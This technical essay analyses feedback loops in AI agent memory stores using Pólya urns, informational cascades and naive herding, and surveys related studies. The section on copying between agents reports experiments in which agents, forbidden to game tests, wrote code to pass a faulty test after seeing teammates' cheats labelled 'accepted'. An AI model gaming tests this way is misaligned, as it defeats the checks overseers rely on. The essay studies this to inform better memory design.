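| 10 | 99.998% | One lesson gets all later uses | Over 99.9% |
| Top-ranked lesson only | 100% | The leader gets every use | 100% |

A single step shows why the behavior changes at γ = 1. When γ = 0.5, a lesson with 60% of the balls has a 55% chance of earning the next one, so its share tends to fall. When γ = 2, its chance is 69%, so its share tends to rise. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, gives the general rule that a share drifts up when the chance of earning the next ball is higher than the share, and down when it is lower. This drift always leads back to an even split when γ is below 1, and leads away from it when γ is above 1.

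When γ is between 0.5 and 1, both lessons' shares approach one half, but one lesson eventually takes a slight, permanent lead. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) proves that a permanent lead emerges exactly when the sum of 1/F(k)² over all counts k is finite, where F(k) is the weight that a count of k gives in the draw. For F(k) = k^γ, this means γ > 0.5. A memory that uses its lessons almost equally could therefore keep favouring the same early leader when it shortens its list, if it ranks lessons by usage count as Codex does.

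### Why one lesson can take all later use

For γ above 1, the agent permanently stops using one of the lessons after some finite number of tasks. Herman Rubin found a proof that replaces the urn with random timers, one for each lesson.

One way to model the urn is to give each lesson its own independent clock, which adds a ball to that lesson each time it rings. When a lesson has k balls, the time until its clock next rings follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/k^γ. With this distribution, the time already spent waiting doesn't affect the time that remains, and when several clocks are running, the chance that a given one rings first is proportional to its rate, k^γ. So the order of the rings has exactly the same probabilities as the order of draws from the urn.

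Now add up the waiting times. A clock that starts with one ball needs, on average,

1 + 1/2^γ + 1/3^γ + 1/4^γ + …

to ring infinitely often. With γ = 1 this sum grows without limit, so both clocks keep ringing for ever. With γ = 2 the sum is only about 1.64, which means that a clock rings infinitely many times in a finite period. Each lesson has a random finishing time of this kind, and the two practically never coincide. Say the backup lesson's clock finishes at 1.2 and the main lesson's at 1.9. By time 1.2, the backup lesson has had infinitely many uses and the main lesson only a handful. Every draw from the urn corresponds to a ring before 1.2, so the main lesson gets no further use.

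The argument still works if the better lesson has a faster clock. Suppose that only successful exports earn a ball, so that the rates are 0.8k² for the main lesson and 0.6k² for the backup lesson. Either clock can still finish first. The backup lesson ends up with all later use in about 37% of histories if both lessons start with one ball, and in about 78% if the backup lesson starts with two. Lock-in in the strict sense can therefore occur even when the score counts only successes.

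Economists know the idea largely through Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into a path that is "not necessarily efficient". In his model, buyers with different tastes arrive in a random order. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even buyers who would otherwise prefer its rival choose the leader, and the gap can only widen. In random-walk terms, the lead has hit an absorbing barrier. If returns diminish with adoption, the barriers reflect instead, as *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains, and the share of time the market spends in each state in the long run does not depend on where it started.

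The agent's situation is worse than the analogy with technology adoption suggests. Adoption can improve a technology, so one with many users may earn part of its lead. The rule "Use the backup first" doesn't improve with use, and succeeds 60% of the time however often the agent follows it.

Lock-in can also be hard to detect early. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, studied how long the losing colour keeps gaining balls. The chance that it collects more than n balls shrinks only in proportion to n^(1−γ). For γ = 2 that is 1/n, but for γ = 1.1 the chance merely halves each time n grows a thousandfold. A designer who tests a memory for a few hundred tasks may well see two lessons both still in use and conclude that the ranking is harmless. Once a leader emerges, it tends to stay. Oliveira showed that if the urn already holds many balls and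 one colour has 52% of them, its share will very probably never drop to 51%.

As γ grows without limit, the rule approaches strict ranking, where a lead of a single ball decides every later draw. Steep rules can come close to this without looking strict. One example is turning raw counts into probabilities with the softmax function, which weights a lesson with k balls by eᵏ. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) analyses such exponential rules. With three colours that start at 6, 4 and 4 balls, the leader has a probability between 65% and 71% of winning every later draw.

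They also compared how large a head start a higher success rate can overcome under different rules. For an urn with many balls, where only successes add more, their condition with γ = 2 implies that the backup lesson almost certainly takes over if it starts with more than 4/7 of the balls (about 57%). Below that, the main lesson takes over because its success rate is higher. Under an exponential rule, the threshold is 50% regardless of the lessons' success rates.

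### When only successes earn a ball

The outcome is much better at γ = 1, provided that failures add no balls. Probabilists call this a randomly reinforced urn, because whether a draw adds a ball depends on chance. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the main lesson's share is certain to approach 1 from any starting counts that give it at least one ball.

The clocks also give the speed. The main lesson's count grows roughly like e^(0.8t) and the backup lesson's like e^(0.6t). The backup count is therefore roughly the main count to the power 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and once the main lesson holds most of the n balls, the backup lesson's share is about

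n^0.75 / n = n^−0.25

multiplied by a constant that depends on the luck of the early draws. Pemantle gives the same formula for clinical trials, where the colours are two treatments and the share is a patient's chance of receiving the worse one. Over 10,000 additions, n^−0.25 falls only tenfold, and every further halving takes 16 times as many balls.

An early lead for the backup lesson makes the wait longer. Ignoring chance fluctuations, a lead of L to 1 lasts until the backup lesson's count has multiplied by L³. If the backup lesson has 30 balls and the main lesson has 10, the main lesson draws level when both have 810. With one export a day, that takes about 2,300 days, or more than six years. The better lesson still wins eventually with probability 1, but for most of those six years the agent starts more mornings with the worse tool than with the better one.

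An early lead fades faster if a failure counts in favour of the rival. Wei and Durham proposed such an urn for medical trials in 1978. In the simplest version, a success adds a ball of the colour drawn and a failure adds a ball of the other colour. If the main lesson has share x, its chance of gaining the next ball is 0.8x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.4x. Franchini shows that when this chance has the form a + bx, with b below 1, the share settles at a/(1 − b), and an initial gap from that value shrinks like n^−(1−b). Here the main lesson's share settles at 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and an early lead fades like n^−0.6. Over 10,000 additions, the lead shrinks about 250-fold instead of tenfold. However, the agent continues to use the backup lesson for a third of its exports, which holds its success rate at 73%.

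An agent could also drop proportional choice and always use the lesson with the better average so far. But then it may never retry a good lesson that had a bad first week, a different danger discussed later.

### Letting old uses fade

A memory that forgets old uses can still entrench an early accident. Suppose the system multiplies every count by 0.9 before adding a ball for the latest use. After a month of daily exports, Monday's ball has lost about 96% of its weight. But the lesson that the agent isn't using fades at the same rate, and only use can restore its weight.

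With this discount, the total weight in the urn settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 balls. Each use of a lesson then moves its share a tenth of the way to 1, and each use of its rival moves it a tenth of the way to 0. As in the Pólya urn, the expected share stays constant, but here the steps don't shrink over time. The share keeps fluctuating until it is so close to 0 or 1 that one of the lessons has practically no chance of being used again.

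Let δₙ be the weight of the nth addition relative to everything already in the urn. Pemantle states that the share ends at 0 or 1 with certainty exactly when the sum δ₁² + δ₂² + … is infinite. In the ordinary Pólya urn, δₙ shrinks like 1/n, so the sum is finite. Discounting at a constant rate keeps δₙ constant, so the sum is infinite. Without any exploration, forgetting therefore leaves only one lesson in use when the memory would otherwise have kept both.

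A lesson's chance of becoming the only one equals its starting share of the weight, so a lesson that starts with 75% has a 75% chance. One lesson takes over fairly quickly. The product of the two lessons' shares, x(1 − x), is 0.25 at an even split and 0 when one lesson has all the weight. Each use reduces the product by 1% on average, so it halves in about 69 uses. If counts faded with a half-life of 14 days, the half-life OpenClaw uses for a note's freshness, and the agent ran one export a day, the product would halve in about 300 days.

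The problem remains even when only successes count. In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) studied an imaginary slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. The levers correspond to our exporters. Under the rule they analysed, each success transfers a fixed fraction of the other lever's weight to the lever that succeeded. They proved that with any constant fraction, the process has a positive probability of ending on the worse lever. For the exporters, a standard small-step approximation puts that probability at roughly one in four if the fraction is a tenth and the backup lesson starts with 75% of the weight.

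The expected loss then grows in proportion to the number of tasks. *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (2015) describes this growth for the simple success-only rule, whose regret grows linearly for some pairs of success rates. Regret is the number of successes lost by not always choosing the better option.

The danger disappears if the fraction shrinks like 1/n, as it does with undiscounted counting, but not if it shrinks even slightly more slowly, such as n^−0.9. Lamberton and colleagues also showed that smaller constant fractions fail less often. Slower forgetting therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

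### Adding random trials to use counts

Exploration seems a natural partner for forgetting because it keeps every lesson in play. Used alone, it pulls two lessons toward equal shares, even if one is better. Suppose that on 10% of mornings the agent ignores the counts and picks one of the two lessons at random, and that every use still earns a ball. A lesson with share x then gets the next ball with probability 0.9x + 0.05. By Franchini's formula, its share settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.9), or one half.

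So the early lead disappears, but each exporter ends up being used on half of the mornings, and 70% of exports succeed on the first try. That is better than being stuck with the backup but worse than always using the main exporter. The random trials produced evidence about which exporter works better, but the use counts don't record it.

The result holds for any amount of exploration, however small. In Bernard Friedman's urn, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Even if the numbers are 1,000 and 1, the shares converge to one half, which Pemantle says "strikes many people as counterintuitive". But slight exploration takes a very long time to work. With 10% exploration, the gap between the two shares shrinks like n^−0.1, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many balls.

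A little exploration may not even do that if the ranking is steeper. Consider an agent that retrieves three of its past runs at random and usually starts with the exporter that most of them started with. Franchini analyzes the equivalent case of customers who consult three earlier purchases. If they follow the majority more than five times in six, the even split becomes unstable. An agent that followed the majority nine times in ten would settle at about 85% for one exporter and 15% for the other, and early luck would largely decide which exporter got the larger share.

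### Weighting each observation by its chance of being made

Police forces have met a similar problem with software that predicts where crime will occur. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn. Each day, a ball drawn from the urn determines which of two areas an officer visits. The software adds a ball for an area only if the officer discovers a crime there, so an area that nobody visits gains none.

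If both areas have the same crime rate, the patrol model is a slowed-down Pólya urn, and the software's long-run estimate is a random number that depends on the starting data. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the software eventually sends the officer to the second area every day. Ensign and colleagues counted this as a failure because they wanted patrols in proportion to crime. The same mathematics applies to the success-only exporters, but the result is desirable there because the goal is to use the better tool every day.

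Their remedy is to discard more of the crimes discovered in the area the officer visits more often. If the officer goes to the first area on 90% of days, the software discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and only 10% of those discovered in the other area. If x is the share of days spent in the first area, the chance of recording a crime is then x(1 − x) times the crime rate in both areas, so the recorded crimes are in proportion to the true rates. Another option is to keep every record and weight it by 1 divided by the chance that the officer would be in that area. Statisticians have used this method, called inverse-probability weighting, since the 1950s to correct surveys that reach some people more often than others.

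Ensign and colleagues tested the idea with data on drug crime in Oakland. They started an urn with 609 balls for the area with the most recorded incidents and 379 for the runner-up, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Based on estimated rates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Its share moved toward 100% in the uncorrected urn, but appeared to settle near the right figure in the corrected one. Filtering the input to PredPol, a commercial prediction program, also brought its predictions close to the right proportions, although they remained noisy. These results assume that officers who visit an area discover crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if they don't.

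In the weighted version of the exporter example, the system records the probability x of choosing a lesson each time the agent uses it. If the export succeeds, the system adds 1/x balls for that lesson. The main lesson then gains x × 0.8 × 1/x = 0.8 balls per task on average, and the backup lesson gains 0.6, regardless of how often the agent uses either. An early lead no longer helps a lesson gain more balls, and its effect on the shares fades like 1/n.

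If the agent keeps choosing lessons in proportion to their balls, though, it will use the main exporter on 0.8/1.4 = 57% of mornings and succeed on 71% of all mornings, barely better than the 70% it would get by choosing between the lessons with a coin toss. The correction fixes the evidence, but the designer still has to decide how the agent chooses. A better rule would divide each lesson's weighted balls by the number of tasks, which gives estimated success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, and then mostly use the lesson with the higher estimate.

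Inverse weighting gives noisy estimates when a lesson is rarely used. If the agent uses the main lesson on 2% of mornings, a single success adds 50 balls. Estimating the main exporter's success rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes about 100 tasks if the agent uses the lesson half the time, and nearly 4,000 if it uses it on 2% of mornings. Under strict ranking, inverse weighting can't help at all, because the second lesson has no chance of being used and there are no observations to weight.

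In this simple example, the success share from the first week also removes the advantage of frequent use, since it divides a lesson's successes by its uses, and it has less noise than inverse weighting. For a lesson used in 2% of tasks, it would reach the same precision in about 800 tasks. Inverse weighting is worth its extra noise when the chance of using a lesson varies with the task. If the system mostly shows the backup lesson on quiet days, when both exporters work well, the plain success share will overstate how well that lesson works. Weighting by the chance of use on each kind of day corrects for this, as long as each lesson gets some use on every kind of day.

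### Where a real memory departs from an urn

Memory stores hold many more than two lessons. Most of the results carry over to any number of colours, including the condition under which one lesson gets all later use. But the models start with every colour in the urn, while an agent keeps writing new lessons. In a Pólya urn, a correct lesson that enters with one ball when an older one has 50 has an expected long-run share of 1/51, or about 2%, so the order of arrival can matter even when the ranking rule is mild.

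Similarity search has the opposite effect. If retrieval depends mainly on how well a lesson's wording matches the task, lessons about exports hardly compete with lessons about invoices. The store then behaves more like many small urns, each with its own chance early draws. A false lesson about exports can't spread to invoices through its count alone, but the agent may draw from the exports urn only a few times a month and so correct the error very slowly.

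The formulas for γ also assume a smooth relation between counts and use. Codex is closer to a step function, because its counts don't exclude any memories until there are more than the maximum number allowed. A score such as OpenClaw's, in which frequency is one of several weighted terms, falls between the two. If the frequency term has a ceiling, a note that has reached it gains nothing from further repetition, a useful limit that the simple urn lacks.

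Editing a memory changes the balls in the urn. When a system merges two notes, it may add their counts together, and when it rewrites a false lesson, it may keep the old count for the new text. Either edit can help or harm, depending on which text survives. Resetting a count is more promising. In *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Lipowska and Lipowski (2018) simulated agents that learn names for objects from one another. An urn with γ = 2 governed each agent's word choices. They point out that accumulated weights soon make it "almost impossible to shift their balance". On a grid, where each agent talked only to its neighbours, the population got stuck with different words in different places. Occasionally replacing an agent with a new one, whose weights were all 1, got the population out of this state. For a single memory store, a reset gives the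 better lesson another chance but no advantage, so it helps only if the new counts depend on outcomes.

The urns above have fixed success rates, but tasks and tools change. If engineers repair the backup exporter after three years so that it works better than the main one, a plain success count will respond very slowly, because each new ball is a tiny part of the total. Discounting would speed up the response but risk losing one of the lessons, so there is good reason to combine it with exploration and a score that records outcomes.

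This literature contains no published measurement of γ for a deployed memory. Gottfried and Grosskinsky say that in urn applications generally, the feedback function is usually hypothetical and can barely be measured. It should be easier to measure for a memory store than for a market, since the designer can read the retrieval code and log every draw. But the designer can't tell from the code how the model chooses among several retrieved lessons. A simple way to test this would be to show the model the same two lessons many times with different use counts attached, and record which one it follows.

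## When repeated agreement adds no new evidence

Economists have found, in work dating back to the early 1990s, that even perfectly rational people who learn from one another can settle on the wrong choice and stay with it. These people are a closer comparison for language models than the urns of the previous section, where counts and chance determine every draw. A language model also reads the task in front of it, which gives it fresh evidence that might correct a bad lesson.

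### How careful people agree on the wrong choice

An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow earlier people, regardless of the person's own information. The term comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In the paper's simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new variety of corn. The new corn is equally likely to be better or worse than the old. Each person gets a private signal, perhaps from a small test plot, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals.

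Suppose that signals are right 70% of the time and that the new corn really is better. Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob can infer Ann's signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees, he does the same as Ann. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he flips a coin. Their choices then have these probabilities:

both adopt: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595

both reject: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195

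they differ: 0.21

If both adopted, Carol adopts too, even if her own signal is negative. Two adoptions favour the new corn by 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3.1 to 1, while her signal counts against it by only 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.3 to 1. By the same reasoning, she rejects after two rejections. If Ann and Bob differed, their choices tell her nothing and she starts afresh, as Ann did. The process repeats until a pair agrees, so the chance that everyone ends up rejecting the better corn is

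0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) = 24.7%

A person acting alone would be wrong 30% of the time, and watching any number of predecessors would lower that by only about five percentage points. If people could see one another's signals instead of just their actions, the majority of 25 signals would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

The missing information stays private. Since Carol adopts regardless of her signal, Dan learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. So does everyone after him. After a million adoptions, the evidence for the new corn is still only 3.1 to 1.

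A cascade is therefore easy to break if people understand how little evidence supports it. Suppose a laboratory publishes a test that favours the old corn, and that such tests are right 57% of the time. This lowers the odds for the new corn from 3.05 to about 2.30, slightly below the 2.33 from one private signal. The next person with a negative signal will reject the new corn, and choices will carry information again. Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated the effect of occasional public signals that are as accurate as private ones. When signals are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in the correct cascade without public signals, and a 98% chance with an average of ten public signals per 1,000 people.

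Banerjee reached a similar conclusion independently in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). As Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, people in Banerjee's model choose a point on a line, and only one point is rewarded. Some people have no signal, and the rest can't tell whether theirs is exactly right or pure noise. Because a near miss gets no reward, compromising between a predecessor's choice and one's own makes no sense. An agent that has to find one exact file path or command is in much the same position.

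### One agent as a line of people

This model can also describe a single agent over repeated runs. Suppose accounting needs the dates in the export file in one of two orders, day first or month first, and the operations agent never hears whether it chose correctly. Each morning's request contains a clue that is right 70% of the time. Earlier runs are the predecessors, today's clue is the private signal, and the stored lesson, "put the month first", is the public record. If the agent stores only the format it used, using the same format on the first two mornings is enough to make it ignore all later clues, and the lesson it settles on has about a one-in-four chance of being wrong.

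A cascade can happen even if the store doesn't keep the full history. In the corn model, the next person can learn as much from the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections as from the whole sequence. A memory that keeps use counts, like the one in Codex, therefore holds enough information for a cascade.

The main weakness of the analogy is that agents often observe outcomes, which the basic model leaves out. An export either produces a file or doesn't, and each result works like a small public signal. The agent in the earlier example knows the exporters' two success rates but not which exporter has which. Monday's run leaves it with odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the backup is better. If it then uses only the backup, each success multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and each failure by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Because the backup really succeeds 60% of the time, the odds typically shrink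 by about 10% a morning and are back to about even after nine or ten mornings.

This works because the agent sees each result, stores it where later runs can read it, and knows enough to recognise a disappointing one. With the date format, the agent sees no result. A score that counts only uses doesn't record results. And an agent that doesn't know how well the main exporter performs may be satisfied with 60%, and then only trying the main exporter would help.

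*Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) gives a general condition for learning from other people's choices alone. If private signals can be arbitrarily strong, rational people eventually make the right choice, because someone may receive a signal strong enough to outweigh even a long run of wrong choices. If signal strength is limited, people can still herd on the wrong choice. The clue about the date format never shifts the odds by more than 2.3 to 1, so it fails the condition. An error message from the accounting software that names the format it expects would come close to meeting it, even if such messages were rare.

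In another respect, the model is too favorable to agents because it assumes that the signals are independent. The same language model reads the clue every morning and may misread it the same way each time.

### Counting one observation five times

Rational followers in an information cascade know that most people are copying, so a little new evidence can change their minds. A memory that adds a point for every mention of a lesson counts copies as new evidence. It therefore loses the sensitivity to new evidence that might have corrected an early mistake.

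Independent signals multiply the odds, so five signals that are each right 70% of the time favor a claim by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, but five copies of one such signal favor it by only 2.3 to 1. An agent that starts at even odds and mistakes the copies for independent signals will be 98.6% confident in the claim when it should be 70% confident. The agent would still favor the claim after four equally reliable independent signals against it, although one should be enough to bring it back to even odds.

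In Nakayashiki's experiment with lucky and unlucky tools, the models already had the log and result of the previous run, so a lesson written from that run gave them no new evidence. A model with information about the lesson's source should have given it no weight. Yet after a chance failure, models with the lesson chose the worse tool far more often than models without it. The prompt described their memory only as coming from earlier runs, so they could not tell that the lesson and the log recorded the same failure.

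Eyster and Rabin's *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010) studies people who make this mistake with one another. A naive herder treats every earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's own signal. Recording more detail doesn't protect such a reader. Suppose the agent stores its exact confidence each morning, expressed as the logarithm of the odds, so that independent signals simply add up. Call the daily clues s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Monday's entry is s₁ and Tuesday's is s₁ + s₂. A rational reader on Wednesday would add the new clue to Tuesday's entry, which already includes Monday's. A naive reader adds both entries:

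s₁ + (s₁ + s₂) + s₃ = 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃

On Thursday the total is 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄, and Monday's weight keeps doubling. By the tenth morning, Monday's clue counts 256 times, as much as the other nine clues together. If the first two clues were wrong and the next eight right, the evidence favours the truth by about 161 to 1, but the agent is almost certain of the wrong answer. When clues are equally strong, the first one almost always determines the agent's conclusion. The naive agent is therefore wrong 30% of the time, more often than the rational people in the corn model, who saw much less evidence.

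An agent can also go wrong by misreading new evidence. Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) models someone who already leans toward one answer and sometimes mistakes contrary evidence for support without noticing. Suppose that signals are right 70% of the time and that the agent misreads half of those that contradict its current view. Once it leans the wrong way, it sees support for its mistake in 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% of the signals, so more evidence tends to make it more wrong. This happens whenever the misreading rate exceeds two sevenths, or about 29%. At a rate of one half, the agent ends up permanently wrong in about 19% of all histories, and in 57% of those that begin with a wrong signal.

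### Agents that reread their own conclusions

Reflexion, a method from 2023, has an agent write down why it failed and read that reflection before trying again. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, analysed logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5 Turbo to play ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent wrote at least one reflection in 50 of the games. In 16 of these, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies of an earlier one. None of the 121 reflections in those 16 games mentioned the object in the task. In one game, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, although the game displayed the task again at every attempt.

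Those 14 reflections repeat one misreading. But repetition alone doesn't show that the memory caused the failures, since a hard task also gives an agent more chances to repeat itself. Dixit and colleagues therefore reran the 16 games and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two games on the first try, after previously needing seven or eight tries. It couldn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts even without the memory. The size of the harm is hard to judge, because the paper gives an average of 7.6 attempts to solve these games but elsewhere counts none of them as solved.

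A newer model, GPT-4o mini, solved only two of the 16 games but named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, so this crude form of the error may be largely limited to older models. The remedy is still useful. Dixit and colleagues used a simple program to list the actions that had no effect and those that the agent kept repeating, and added the list to the reflection prompt. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, the average rate of near-copies fell from 64% to 10%, and the agent solved three games.

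Some agents keep one running summary and rewrite it after every step. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, point out that when successive summaries repeat a claim, the model may simply have copied it forward. They call the persistence of errors copied this way self-consistency bias, and document it in a single trajectory, where a wrong claim persisted despite observations that should have corrected it. They also warn against judging a remedy only by how many errors it removes, because an empty summary would also contain no errors.

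Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, isolated the loop of writing and rereading. They invented a company and a financial figure for it, then filled a store with ten records, nine of which had one digit of the figure wrong. At each of 150 steps, software gave a model eight randomly chosen records and a plain question about the figure, then added the model's answer to the store without deleting anything. Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with a false majority, usually an overwhelming one. The store largely recovered in 39 runs, and the other eight ended in between.

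Chance at the start of a run could decide the outcome. In two runs with Gemma 3 27B, the model's first eight records included seven false ones. The store ended up 7% false in the run where the model wrote the true figure, and 99% false in the run where it wrote the false one. The model had written 150 of the 159 false records in the second store, nearly all of them repeats of the original error. In a score based on the number of records, these repeats would have counted as overwhelming confirmation.

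Siding with nine records against one is reasonable if nothing else is known, so a bad outcome from that start is not very surprising. A more worrying result came from a smaller test, where about half of the runs ended with a false majority even though only one of the ten original records was false. That figure fell to 3% when the software ranked records by their similarity to the question, which made it return nearly the same records every time. But ranking seems to have preserved whichever majority the store began with, since every ranked run that started with mostly false records also ended with a false majority.

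A filter that admitted a new record only if it agreed with the majority had a similar effect. It helped mostly true stores but left mostly false stores about 99% false with every model. Adding 15 verified answers worked better, especially when they were added early. Without them, a false majority won in 47% of runs, compared with 40% when they came last, 33% when they were spread evenly and 20% when they came first.

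These experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because a model's only information about an invented figure comes from the store. When Chen and colleagues used the capitals of 36 real places and showed the models only false records, the models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the places least familiar to them and 41% for the most familiar, compared with 100% for invented facts. Real stores also delete and rewrite entries, and nobody has measured how often they behave like the one in these experiments.

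### Copying between agents

When several agents share a record, one agent's output can become another's evidence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid forbade them to write code just to satisfy the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. The agents could read their teammates' submissions, and 94% cheated when these included a cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% when they included only honest work.

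The first accepted cheat in the record had the largest effect, raising the share of cases in which GPT-4.1 cheated from 9% to 86%. With three accepted cheats, the share was 94%. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This resembles a cascade, and like a cascade, it was easy to disrupt when the record didn't label the cheat as "accepted". One cheater in an unlabelled record led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

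The label is also the reason to be careful with the comparison. People in a cascade are trying to find out what is true, while Vaid's agents already knew the rule. They seem to have taken the label as permission, and they learned how to cheat from the code. Agents could learn the method even from a rejected cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

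The results are mixed for an agent that reads only its own memory. Agents copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt in 72 of 84 cases, not far below the 84 of 84 for a cheat presented as a teammate's. But little of the effect carried over to a new problem through written notes. Fresh agents given only a predecessor's notes cheated in 39% of cases if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and in 32% if it had seen an empty record. The results also varied by model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

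### Counting each source once

A better score counts the independent observations behind a lesson instead of how often the lesson appears. For this, the store has to record with each entry the run that produced it, the memory items the model had read before writing it, and any result from outside the model. Software can then trace every entry back to its original observations and count each observation once. The table applies this method to a week of notes about the date format.

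| Entry saying "put the month first" | What it rests on | Count of mentions | Count of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's note | Monday's clue | 1 | 1 |
| Tuesday's note | Monday's note | 2 | 1 |
| Wednesday's note | Wednesday's clue, which the agent interpreted before opening the store | 3 | 2 |
| Weekly summary | The three notes | 4 | 2 |
| Edited summary | The weekly summary | 5 | 2 |

Counting the five mentions as independent evidence gives odds of 69 to 1, but the two clues behind them support odds of only 5.4 to 1. If each clue were counted once, OpenClaw's boost for notes that its nightly process revisits would add nothing, because a revisit contains no new observation.

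The rule must exclude only the agent's agreement with its own lesson, not the results of acting on it. If a stored lesson leads the agent to try the backup exporter, the lesson influenced the choice but not whether the exporter worked. The result is therefore a new observation and should count for or against the lesson.

Separate runs aren't always separate evidence either. If the main exporter fails on Monday and Tuesday because of one server outage, the two failures have a single cause. For partly dependent observations, statisticians use a correction that gives a rough idea of how many independent ones they are worth:

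effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ is the average correlation between them. Five notes with an average correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.7 independent notes. Chen and colleagues applied this formula to their own experiment, in which the five models shared the same random starting conditions, and found that 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent runs.

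Labeling the entries and leaving the rest to the model probably isn't enough. When Chen and colleagues labeled records by source, the labels helped only if they correlated with the truth. A label such as "written by the agent" didn't, because an agent that reads true records mostly writes true ones. This is a reason to have software do the counting and show the model the result, although neither Chen and colleagues nor Vaid tested such a score.

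Source counting can't recover clues that the agent never wrote down. To preserve them, the agent would have to record its own reading of the evidence before it opens the memory store. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, similarly voted in reverse order of seniority so that junior judges couldn't simply follow their elders, according to Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey. An agent needn't record its own reading first on every run, since one public signal per hundred decisions was enough in the corn model to make the correct cascade nearly certain.

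The method also doesn't catch the misreadings that Rabin and Schrag describe. If the agent reads an ambiguous error message as support for its lesson on five different mornings, the software will count all five readings because each comes from a new run. Only a check that doesn't share the agent's expectations can help, such as the program Dixit and colleagues used to identify failed actions.

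## Why a success count can credit the wrong lesson

Counting successes may help guard against lessons that merely repeat one another, because whether an export produces a file doesn't depend on what the agent expected. But the count can credit the wrong lesson, because each result comes from a whole run and the agent usually reads several lessons before it acts. Suppose the system shows the agent three lessons before an export: "use the backup first", "check the date format before uploading" and "save the file in the accounting folder". If the backup works and the file arrives, the system has one success to divide among the three lessons.

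Working out how much each lesson contributed is called credit assignment, a problem AI researchers have discussed since the 1960s. A program learning chess must work out which of its moves won the game, and the order of the moves helps somewhat. An agent reads its lessons all at once, so it has no order to use. The easiest solution is to give equal credit to every lesson the agent read.

### A score with two counters

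Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposed a score of this kind, called Memory Worth. For each lesson, the system counts the successful and the failed runs in which it retrieved the lesson:

Memory Worth = successes with the lesson present / all outcomes with the lesson present

A lesson with no outcomes yet gets 0.5. After Tuesday's export, all three lessons gain a success.

The store needs to keep counts of both successes and runs, because the success rate alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A lesson with 80 successes in 100 runs and a lesson with 8 in 10 both score 0.80. Two more failures would lower the first to 0.78 and the second to 0.67. A standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 71% to 87% for the first lesson and from 49% to 94% for the second, so the second may work only half the time.

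In the experiments, Simsek left a memory unclassified until it had been retrieved ten times, then labeled it high-value if its score was above 0.60 and low-value if it was below 0.40. "Use the backup first" would fall on the border of the high-value group because the fixed thresholds don't account for the main exporter's 80% success rate.

### What the score measures in the long run

Simsek proves that, under certain conditions, a lesson's Memory Worth converges with probability 1 to the success rate of the runs that include it. Every lesson must keep some minimum chance of retrieval, and the success rate of runs with the lesson must not change over time. The system also must not choose lessons according to how the task is likely to turn out, for instance by saving some of them for hard tasks. (The formal version of this last condition is stronger. It makes retrieval independent of the outcome,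 which, taken literally, would give every lesson the same score.)

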